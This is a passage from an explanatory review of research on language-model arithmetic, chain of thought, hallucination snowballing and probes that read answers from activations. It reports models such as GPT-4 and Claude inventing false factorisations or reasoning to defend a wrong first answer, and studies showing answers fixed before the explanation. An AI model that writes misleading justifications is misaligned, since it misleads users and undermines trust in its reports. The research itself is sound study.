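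The researchers also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the rotation puzzle in words. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for lists of four rotations and 29% for lists of eight. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than 3% right at any length, and they did just as badly on the two easier versions. The theory proposed by He and colleagues can't explain this result, which they present as the return to baseline it predicts, because a four-layer transformer with the right training can combine about 30 rotations in one pass, and the Qwen3 models have far more than four layers. The Qwen3 models had no special training for the puzzle and had to look up every rotation in a table in the prompt.

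### Why training fails to produce multiplication

Bai and colleagues found a similar gap between what a transformer can do and what it learns to do. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a 2-layer model got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better.

They then trained the 2-layer model with a different method, called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the working, with every partial product and running sum. After each round of training, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working. Two layers were therefore enough, so the 12-layer model must have failed for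 a reason other than lack of depth.

In the first layer of the successful model, attention at each token picks out a pair of digits, one from each number, and the model stores their product there. In the second layer, the model gathers the products needed for each answer digit at the token where it predicts that digit. For the hundreds digit, it gathers information that includes a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, along with information about the columns to the right.

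The researchers made the task easier by having their models read and write numbers backwards, units first, so 4042 would appear as 2404. Each digit then depends only on products from its own column and the columns already written, and the model gets another forward pass for each digit it writes. A chatbot writing numbers in the usual order doesn't have this advantage.

The model with ordinary training learned the units, the tens and the leading digit early, and the hundreds somewhat later, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. About 81% of its digits were correct, but almost every product had a mistake in the middle. Such an answer has the right size and the right final digits, so a quick check of either would not reveal the error.

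The middle columns combine the most products. In a four-digit multiplication, the thousands column needs four products plus the carry from the columns to its right. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a solution that gets the easy digits right but never learns these long-range dependencies. They tested this by also training the model to predict the column total from its activations at each digit. With this extra training and no chain of thought at any stage, the 2-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

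They also take their results as evidence that a bigger model doesn't help, which is less convincing. One study they cite fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on multiplication, and its accuracy levelled off at 95%, which is too low for a calculator but far above 1%. Among general-purpose models, they list GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 as failing at four-digit multiplication, and they note that newer commercial models that succeed may be using a calculator tool.

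*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that multiplication has no long-range dependencies. On paper, long multiplication is a grid in which each step uses only neighbouring cells. Writing the digits in a single line, as language models require, makes the dependencies long. With the digits arranged in a grid, a model that repeats one local operation needs only 321 parameters to multiply. This doesn't help a chatbot, which has to read its input as a line of tokens, but it supports the view that the difficulty comes from how models represent and learn the task.

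### Accuracy on short calculations

Most people ask chatbots for shorter calculations than these, and for those shorter calculations the number of steps predicts accuracy less well than the theory might suggest. Mamidanna and colleagues measured how often two closely related Meta models answered correctly with no working. They used whole numbers from 0 to 100 and kept only problems whose answer was a whole number from 0 to 999.

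| Calculation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 51.8% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 81.4% |
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 95.6% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 97.7% |

Both models did better at adding three numbers than at adding two. Llama-3-8B got fewer than a third of the A − B + C problems right, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, got nearly all of them. Differences this large between such similar models suggest that prompt wording and training details matter a great deal. Only the three-number prompts had spaces around the symbols, which may also have affected the comparison with two-number problems.

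A third number might make a sum only slightly harder because the order of the numbers in A + B + C doesn't matter, so the model can add all three at once. Mamidanna and colleagues found no sign that Llama-3-8B works out A + B at an earlier token, stores the result there and adds C later. A long sum is therefore not necessarily a multi-step problem for a model.

Llama-3-8B scored well on multiplication, but the limit of 999 on answers excludes 47 × 86 and most other products of two-digit numbers. Older models did badly even on these easier problems, with GPT-J getting 31.6% right and Pythia-6.9B 13.1%.

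Calculations that mix operations have to be done in a set order, so in 2 + 3 × 3 the model has to multiply before it can add. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2-3B on 8,547 such expressions, some with brackets. Each had three numbers from 1 to 9, and every intermediate result was a positive whole number. The model got 4,401 right, or 51%. In 2,799 of those, the researchers found that the intermediate result, such as the 9 in 2 + 3 × 3, became the most probable token at some layer. They didn't look at the expressions the model got wrong, so it isn't clear whether it failed at the first step or the second.

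An older result from a larger model is consistent with this. Dziri and colleagues (2023), as cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, found that GPT-4 did worse as the longest chain of dependent steps in a problem grew.

### How numbers are split into tokens

Mamidanna and colleagues chose their limit of 999 because the models they tested have a single token for every number up to that size. A model therefore has to produce the whole answer in one pass. For a product such as 12 × 34 = 408, it can't write the 4 and then use another pass to work out the 0 and the 8.

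Under this system, 4042 needs at least two tokens, which are 404 and 2 if the software splits it from the left. The first token then sets three digits at once, including the middle ones, which were hardest for Bai and colleagues' models. Only the last digit remains, and it depends only on 7 × 6. The token 404 also has different values in different numbers, since it means 404 on its own but 4040 at the start of 4042.

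Other models use one token per digit, so they write 4042 in four passes. The first pass only has to produce the first 4, and each later pass can use the digits already written. The benefit is limited because the model must compute the carry into the thousands before writing any of the lower digits.

Results for different models are hard to compare because a four-digit answer can take two passes or four. But tokenization doesn't fully explain errors in immediate answers. In the counting experiment in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), every word in the list was exactly one token, and three of the five models still gave the wrong count.

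### The same models with and without working

The clearest way to measure how answering immediately affects a model's accuracy is to give it the same problems with and without written working. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their problems also required the model to find hidden values. A study from May 2026 used ordinary word problems and smaller models.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the first 500 test problems of GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The models first attempted the problems with written working. Liu then gave each model problems it had solved and made it answer immediately by starting its reply with "####", the marker that comes before the final answer in GSM8K.

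| Model | With working, all 500 problems | Instant, only problems solved with working | Instant, all 500, if it failed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 67.0% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.6% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 66.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The middle column covers only problems that the model had already solved with working, so its score with working on those problems is 100% by definition. Comparing 10.6% with 67.0% would be misleading because the two figures describe different sets of problems. The last column makes them comparable by assuming that the model would also fail, without working, every problem it had failed with working. This estimate is rough, because the model might have answered a few of those problems correctly, but it is probably close.

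The percentages for Llama and Gemma are also based on very few correct answers, about four each out of roughly 210 and 290 problems. When Liu gave Gemma complete and correct working in the same layout, it produced the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the other two models. Part of Gemma's failure may therefore come from trouble with the format rather than arithmetic.

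Liu also gave Qwen correct working that stopped before the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of the problems that needed one more operation and 22.5% of those that needed more than one.

He and colleagues tested four larger reasoning models on harder mathematics. They let each model write its full chain of thought, then replaced it with filler and made the model answer immediately. Three of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Qwen3-32B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the replacement lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points, to zero.

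They also tried keeping part of the working. Qwen3-32B scored 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% on the AIME problems when given the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain. The kept part already contained the correct answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems. So a partial chain helped mainly when it had already reached the answer, and on problems this difficult the model usually hadn't reached it near the start.

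In these experiments, the researchers cut off the reasoning of four models that had learned to reason at length, which is different from switching a commercial model to its non-reasoning mode. A model trained to give short replies might do better, and it might also write a few lines of working if allowed to.

### Model size or reasoning mode

People tend to run small models without reasoning, so it is easy to confuse the effect of size with the effect of omitting written working. The MATH-500 results separate the two fairly well. Without written working, the four models scored between 13% and 33%, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, did best. With it, each model gained more than 50 points, so even the weakest must have scored about 65%, roughly twice Qwen3-32B's score without working. On this test, letting a model write its working made more difference than a twentyfold increase in size, although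 Qwen3-32B also differs from the others in its training.

He and colleagues point out that written working helped models of every size by about the same amount. Larger models could answer more problems without written working, but the number they could solve only with it did not fall. With written working, the leading reasoning models now solve nearly all MATH-500 problems.

Model size affects some answers given without written working. Venkatesh asked five models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, and told them to reply with only a number. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly, but the 1.5-billion version answered 8. Llama 3.2 answered 8 with 1 billion parameters and 14 with 3 billion. Putting commas between the words corrected the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the smallest Qwen, so they probably had enough layers to count to ten.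 Venkatesh could also read the correct count from the activations of all three models that got it wrong.

The number of parameters isn't a reliable guide to a model's depth. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, the same as GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters. The number of parameters also doesn't determine how well a model has learned arithmetic. GPT-J and Llama-3-8B are similar in size, but GPT-J got less than a third of Mamidanna and colleagues' multiplication problems right, while Llama-3-8B got more than nine tenths right.

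## Is 9677 prime? A wrong first word and the false proof that follows

A model that answers a yes-or-no question with its first token has to do any calculation for that answer in one forward pass. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said it was not, and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no.

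The second answer was right. 13 × 744 is 9672, which leaves a remainder of 5, and 13 × 745 is 9685. The last digits alone show that the factorisation is false, since 3 × 5 = 15 and the product must end in 5.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang and colleagues call one "snowballed" if the model wrote it to support an earlier mistake but rejects it when asked about it separately. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, is now dated. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat, all non-reasoning models from 2022 or 2023. The Meta model has 70 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

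### Twenty-five divisions or one word

To check by hand that 9677 is prime, a person can divide it by every prime up to its square root, about 98.4, because any larger factor would be paired with a factor below 98.4. Each of the 25 primes in that range, from 2 to 97, leaves a remainder, so 9677 is prime, but GPT-4 wrote "No" after a single forward pass.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no transformer can test for primes in one pass, citing the theory of fixed-depth computation described earlier. But that theory probably matters little for numbers of four or five digits. The 25 divisions don't depend on one another, so a model could do them in parallel in the same layers. It could also memorise the 2,262 primes below 20,000. GPT-4's results suggest it had not learned to do either reliably.

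A model that can't work out the answer still has to write something, and "No" is a good guess. Only about 11% of the whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 are prime. Even among those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, only about 28% are prime.

### Three sets of 500 questions

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. In the first, they asked whether a number was prime, using randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer was always yes. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, using only pairs for which the answer was no. In the third, they listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities in each question and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. To support a wrong answer to any of these questions, a model has to invent something specific, such as a factor, a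 senator or a flight.

GPT-3.5 began its reply with yes or no 98.4% of the time, and GPT-4 95.7% of the time. LLaMA often took a few more tokens to answer. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, it also gave a justification. The researchers extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation, for example "Is 9791 divisible by 13? Answer with either Yes or No."

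| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes: wrong answers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| Primes: false claims later rejected | 36.9% | 92.5% | 86.7% |
| Senators: wrong answers | 30.6% | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| Senators: false claims later rejected | 68.6% | 74.3% | 97.0% |
| Flights: wrong answers | 82.0% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Flights: false claims later rejected | 96.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
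| Average: wrong answers | 60.1% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Average: false claims later rejected | 67.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

(The paper gives GPT-3.5's 68.6% as 98 claims out of 153, which is really 64.1%. If the count is right, the average should be about 66%.)

The averages of 67%, 87% and 94% are the study's best-known result, but they obscure a large difference on the arithmetic questions. GPT-3.5 rejected only 36.9% of its false factors when asked about them in a fresh conversation. It accepted the rest even though it had not already answered "No" in that conversation, so it may simply have been bad at division.

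GPT-4's 92.5% is hard to interpret because the right answer was yes for every question about a prime and no for every follow-up about a false factor. A model that always answered "No" would get every prime wrong and then reject every false factor it had given, which would look like perfect snowballing.

Zhang and colleagues reran the questions in March 2024, and the results were closer to that pattern. GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes composite and rejected 96.8% of its false claims about them. GPT-3.5's error rate on primes rose from 67.8% to 94.6%, and the share of its false claims that it rejected rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. A question set that also included composite numbers and true factors would show how much of this is a habit of answering "No".

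This objection applies less to the senator questions because the follow-ups had two parts, often with different correct answers. GPT-4's original answer was that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately, it correctly answered that he had represented New Hampshire and that his alma mater was Bowdoin College. The original answer had also mentioned Bowdoin, but added that Hale went on to Pennsylvania's law school.

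### Random sampling and step-by-step prompts

In the main experiment, the software always picked the most probable token, which corresponds to a temperature of 0. The researchers also tried random sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Higher temperatures make the software pick less probable tokens more often. GPT-4 got 374 primes wrong at temperature 0, 365 at 0.6 and 377 at 0.9. Over the same three settings, LLaMA's errors on primes rose from 248 to 286 and then 314.

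Sampling can save a reply from a wrong first word if the right one has a reasonable chance of being drawn, as it does on at least some questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes confident wrong answers in which the model had assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 20%. But sampling can also replace a right first word with a wrong one, and in either case the model writes the word without first working out the answer.

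Beam search is, in principle, a more promising remedy. It keeps several candidate replies going at once and chooses the one with the highest overall probability, so a reply that starts badly can lose to one that starts well. With ten candidates, LLaMA's errors fell from 248 to 176 on primes and from 487 to 459 on flights, but rose from 265 to 365 on senators. The total stayed at 1,000 wrong answers out of 1,500.

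Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped the two OpenAI models far more. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 500 without and with this prompt.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 → 2 | 374 → 37 | 248 → 367 |
| Senators | 153 → 0 | 435 → 0 | 265 → 200 |
| Flights | 410 → 139 | 442 → 21 | 487 → 436 |

LLaMA did much worse on primes with the prompt, and its total hardly changed. A model can also make a mistake partway through its working. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then based its next step on the one that didn't exist. GPT-4 still got 37 primes wrong, and in 35 of those cases it rejected its own false claim when asked separately.

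The researchers then made the questions harder by asking about three numbers, three states or three routes at a time. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 352 of the 500 prime questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 214 wrong. When they read the replies, they found that the models were again committing to an answer too early. (Their sample question, which asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime, contains a slip of its own, since 2171 is 13 × 167.)

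### Why the model writes a false factor instead of a correction

Suppose a model has written "No, 9677 is not a prime number. It can be factored into". Any pair of factors it writes next will be false, because 9677 has no factors other than 1 and itself. To avoid a false statement, the model would have to stop and retract its claim. In ordinary text, a sentence like this almost always continues with two factors, so the model is far more likely to write a pair of factors than a retraction.

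Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data makes this worse. Someone who notices a mistake in a draft usually deletes it, so published text rarely shows a wrong statement followed by its correction. A model trained on such text learns to treat the preceding text as correct.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a more general account of how earlier text can lead a model to a false statement. They measure how much more likely a word becomes when certain other words appear before it, even if those words aren't next to each other. In one example, OLMo-7B was completing a passage about a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for the film, although he wasn't born in New York. Sun and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that snowballing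 works the same way, with a false premise strengthening the association with a false continuation.

GPT-4 may have given a factorisation because doing so was consistent with its earlier "No", but that doesn't explain why it gave 13 × 745. The papers print three of GPT-4's false factorisations.

| Prime | GPT-4's factorisation | True product |
|---|---|---|
| 9677 | 13 × 745 | 9685 |
| 10733 | 3 × 3577 | 10731 |
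| 9791 | 13 × 751 | 9763 |

Each product is within 0.3% of the prime but ends in the wrong digit. After writing 13, GPT-4 had to divide 9677 by 13 without writing out any steps. The result is about 744.4, close to the 745 it gave. So the model may have estimated a second factor of roughly the right size, though three examples are too few to establish this.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published results from asking current chatbots the same prime-number questions in instant mode. A chatbot's answer about 9677 would be weak evidence, because the example is well known and may be in the training data. A fair test would need new numbers, both prime and composite.

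The closest recent study, *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026), used obscure factual questions. It collected 111 replies in which a model stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. ALLaM-2-7B supplied 72 of the replies, and the rest came from GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of replies with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

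This is weaker support for snowballing than it looks, because replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one. The different wrong fact left 60.8% of replies free of further errors, compared with 54.6% for the correct fact, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked each one again on its own. So the first mistake did influence what followed, but without it the models would still rarely have given the right answer.

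The results differ from GPT-4's partly because the questions differ. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to make the false claims easy to check, while Sadi and colleagues used facts that the models rarely had. None of the 111 replies contained a correction, but this is weak evidence of how often models retract mistakes, because the researchers kept only replies that built on the mistake and removed those that hedged.

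Errors seem to cluster more in larger models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. A false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball mistakes faster, but the ratio rises partly because the larger model makes fewer fresh mistakes. The chance of a false claim after a true one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios puts the chance of a false claim after another false claim at about 80% in the smallest model and about 50% in the larger one. The larger model was therefore less likely to add a second false claim, although a first false claim predicted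 another more strongly.

### When a model takes an answer back

Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer, but only in very few cases. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often this happens in three non-reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call it retraction when a model acknowledges, without being prompted, that the answer it has just given is wrong.

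One of their questions asks for a politician born in New York City. The researchers started the model's reply with a wrong answer it had given earlier, such as Hillary Clinton, and let it continue. They used only answers that the model could identify as wrong, for instance by giving a different birthplace when asked where Clinton was born.

| Model | Retracted, people matching two conditions | Retracted, children of named parents |
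|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models rarely retracted, but when they did, the answer was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases.

Yang and Jia tested whether the model's activations register the mistake even when the model doesn't mention it. They trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated questions, then applied it to the activations just after each answer. The probe was poor at identifying wrong answers but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. So in most of these cases the activations resembled those that follow a correct answer, even though the same model would reject the answer in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia call this internal signal the model's momentary belief.

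They then changed the signal directly. For each layer, they calculated the average activations after correct answers and subtracted the average after incorrect ones, which gave a direction v. They added or subtracted a multiple of v at the last token of a new answer:

h′ = h ± αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the altered list and α sets the strength of the change. When they subtracted v, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, compared with almost none when they added it. The signal therefore causally affects retraction. But the test set also included correct answers, so subtracting v makes a model more likely to retract without making it better at spotting mistakes.

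A model also can't correct an answer if it stops writing. On the questions with two conditions, Llama3.1-8B ended its reply right after the name 74% of the time. With v subtracted, it almost always kept writing, often adding details such as a birthplace that could reveal the mistake. Asking for an explanation also keeps the model writing, though GPT-4 usually responded by defending its answer.

The same intervention sometimes worked on arithmetic. Yang and Jia found GSM8K word problems in which Llama3.1-8B made a mistake partway through its working, and subtracted v at the token where the mistake occurred. In 20% of these cases, the model retracted the step and then reached the right answer.

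Training can make retraction more common. Yang and Jia fine-tuned models to retract wrong answers and keep correct ones, which also made the internal signal more accurate. They excluded reasoning models because these already retract often, with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not right".

### Answer-first and working-first prompts

If an early answer causes false explanations, the same model should do better when it writes its working first. This effect was large on Yu and colleagues' hidden-value problems, described earlier. Their answer-first prompt required the reply to open with the word "Answer:" and the number in a box, with the reasoning below under its own heading.

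Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, used the simpler question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, which many chatbots were getting wrong at the time. Asked in the ordinary way, Anthropic's Claude compared the digits first and correctly concluded that 9.9 is larger. When Xie told it to give the answer before the logic, it began by saying that 9.11 is larger.

In the explanation that followed, Claude was clearly defending its first line. It compared the tenths, 9 against 1, and noted that 9.9 appeared larger at that point. It then wrote that it must continue to the hundredths, where 9.11 has a 1 and 9.9 has nothing, and decided that 9.11 was larger. It rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 and still reached the same conclusion. Most of its statements are true, but it was wrong to continue past the tenths, which had already settled the comparison.

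In a small follow-up, Xie asked GPT-3.5 each of 30 questions in both orders, and the two answers contradicted each other on 7 of them. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Xie suggests asking the model to review both replies and decide, and reports that this improves accuracy over asking directly.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompting method called STAR stopped helping when other instructions in the prompt made the model state its conclusion first.

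Writing the working first doesn't help with every task. In *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025), Qwen2.5 was slightly more accurate at choosing between pairs of network diagrams when it chose first and explained afterwards. Comparing two pictures may need little step-by-step calculation, so written working may help less than it does in arithmetic.

### Sound explanations written after the answer

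Zhang and colleagues chose questions for which any wrong answer would need a false claim to support it, so their results don't show how often models give false explanations for correct answers. If the question were about 9673 instead of 9677, "No" would be correct, and the model could support it with a true factorisation, 17 × 569. The model would still have to find those factors, but it could justify its first word without writing anything false.

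Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, provide some evidence that explanations given after an answer can be sound. They had a version of GPT-3 solve short word problems with numerical answers. They then showed it each problem with its own reply, followed by the same problem with letters in place of the numbers, and asked for a formula. For a problem whose answer was 2, the formula might be w − x − y. A formula is a useful explanation because a computer can check it by substituting numbers for the letters.

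If the formula disagreed with the earlier answer, the researchers asked again and told the model to follow that answer. The final formulas were correct for 68.3% of problems, compared with 59.7% when the model hadn't seen its earlier reply. With a step-by-step prompt, the figures were 71.7% and 64.2%. Seeing the earlier reply therefore made the model's formulas correct more often, although that reply could include some working as well as the number.

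Even with the extra instruction, the formula's result matched the model's answer for only 64.9% of problems, or 74% with step-by-step prompting. As with Haiku's account of 36 + 59, a correct formula doesn't show that GPT-3 used it to get the number. But the user can check the formula regardless of how the model reached its answer.

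## Answers that can be read inside the model before it explains itself

When a model writes its answer before its explanation, as GPT-4 did with 9677, the explanation can't have produced the answer. If the model writes its working first, the working can produce the answer, but it may also just lead to an answer the model had already chosen.

Researchers have found good evidence that small models can settle on an answer before they explain it. This evidence comes mostly from questions a model can answer from general knowledge. In the arithmetic researchers have tested, models seem to calculate each result as they write out the steps.

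### Reading a digit from the activations

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (CoT stands for chain of thought), gave models short problems in which letters stand for numbers:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The prompt included three solved examples in the same form, so the model knew to write its working like this:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

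The letters, digits and plus or minus signs varied between problems, but every value was a single digit. Each problem took one to three steps of arithmetic. The researchers tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and nearly all of them solved almost every problem. The smallest, Llama3.2-3B, got 93% right on two-step problems like the one above but only 38% on three-step problems.

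To find out when a model has worked out that B is 5, the researchers trained probes. They ran the model on 10,000 problems and recorded its activations at one token and one layer. The probe turns this list of numbers, h, into a score for each digit d from 0 to 9:

score(d) = w(d) · h + b(d)

Here w(d) is a list of weights for that digit, b(d) is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe's guess is the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the guesses as accurate as possible. The researchers then tested the probe on 2,000 new problems, and repeated this for every token, layer and letter. If the probes fail at every layer up to some token and succeed from there on, the model probably computed the value around that token.

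A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has done the calculation, because the probe may have done it. Suppose the activations at some token contain only the two numbers being added, a and b. The formula allows the probe to give each digit d the score 2d(a + b) − d², which is highest when d = a + b. With 2 and 3, the digit 5 scores 25 while 4 and 6 both score 24, so the probe would report 5 even though the model had not added anything.

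The model may also hold a number in its activations and never use it. To check for this, researchers need to change the activations and measure whether the output changes.

### When the digits become readable

The table gives the accuracy of the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B. "Before" covers all the tokens of the question, and "during" covers the tokens of the written working.

| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Before | During |
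|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the model began its working, the probes could barely read the final answers to two- and three-step problems. The probes for several models levelled off at exactly 17.8%, which is probably about what a probe would score by always guessing the most common digit. The probes could always read a value stated in the question, such as B = 2. They could read the result of a single step about half the time at best, and some of that success may have come from the probes doing the arithmetic themselves.

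The other models gave similar results on the two-step problem. Before the models wrote any working, probe accuracy for B ranged from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) to 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, and for A it was never above 26%. In all nine models, probe accuracy first passed 90% in the equation that states the result, just before the model wrote the digit.

One set of problems contained an equation that the model didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5 in a question about A and B. The best probe for C reached 43.7% before the working and 23.7% during it. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids calculating what it won't use. But in the same problems, the probe for B, which the model needed, reached only 47.7% before the working. The large difference between B and C appeared later, when the model wrote out B and left out C.

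### Copying activations from one problem to another

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which activations the answer depends on. They replaced some of the model's activations on one problem with its activations at the same positions on another, as Baeumel and colleagues did with 347 + 231. If the model gives the other problem's answer, the replaced activations must affect the answer.

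The researchers replaced the model's activations for one equation at a time, four layers at a time, with activations from another problem, and kept the written working fixed. Suppose the model is solving A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, whose answer is 6, and the replacements come from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, whose answer is 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the later part of the working often changed the answer to 7, while replacing those in the question had little effect.

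The digit 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly on the activations at "B = 5", two equations earlier. It did not depend on those at "B = 2 + 3", which the model would have needed to redo the sum. So the model apparently retrieves the 5 it has already written, which fits the idea that the text serves as an external memory.

The models could also have solved many of these problems without any working. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of the two-step problems correctly when the solved examples showed only the final answer, and 99.5% with the intermediate result written down. A model that can answer immediately doesn't necessarily have the answer ready while it writes the working, because when it has to answer immediately, it can calculate the answer at the last token, just before writing it. Mamidanna and colleagues found most of the adding in Llama-3-8B at that token. This could explain why the probes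 could hardly find the answer before the working began.

The researchers kept the working fixed during these tests, so they measured only how the working and the question affect the answer. They didn't test whether something in the question also determines which working the model writes, which they say was outside the study's scope.

### An earlier version with a different result

The published study reverses part of what the same group first reported. In the earlier version, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve the one-step parts of a problem before the working begins. For B in the two-step problem, their best probe for Qwen2.5-7B reached 99.7% before the working, compared with 50.5% in the published version.

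The most likely reason is a change in how the researchers tested the probes. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result (counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately and leaving out negative results). The 10,000 training problems would have contained practically all of them many times. A probe could learn that activations for 2 and 3 with a plus sign go with 5, without the model having added anything. For the published version, the researchers made sure that no calculation in the test problems had appeared in the training problems. The probes still reached 100% during the working, so a probe can pass the stricter test when the model has done the calculation.

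The earlier version also included an intervention that seemed to confirm the early answers. The researchers changed the last number in each question, turning 2 + 4 into 2 + 3, for instance, and copied activations from the changed question into the original. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the changed answer in all 2,000 test problems. But the copied activations included those at the changed number, so the model may have read a 3 instead of a 4 and then calculated the new answer in its working as usual.

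Another result from the earlier version is easier to interpret. The researchers copied the same activations but made the model continue from the original working, which contained 2 + 4. The final answer agreed with the written working in all 2,000 cases, so the text overrode whatever the activations in the question contained.

### Yes-or-no questions

Pre-committed answers show up much more clearly outside arithmetic. Cox and colleagues tested five non-reasoning models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion) on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a description of three objects in order.

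The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. To build their probe, they took the average activations at each layer over the questions that the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average over those it answered no, which gave a direction w.

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between the question's activations and w, which is higher the more closely their directions match. The order of options A and B varied at random, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning, not just its letter.

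They measured the probe's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered yes than to a randomly chosen one it answered no. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

| Questions | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Average accuracy without working | Average accuracy with working |
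|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social rules | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
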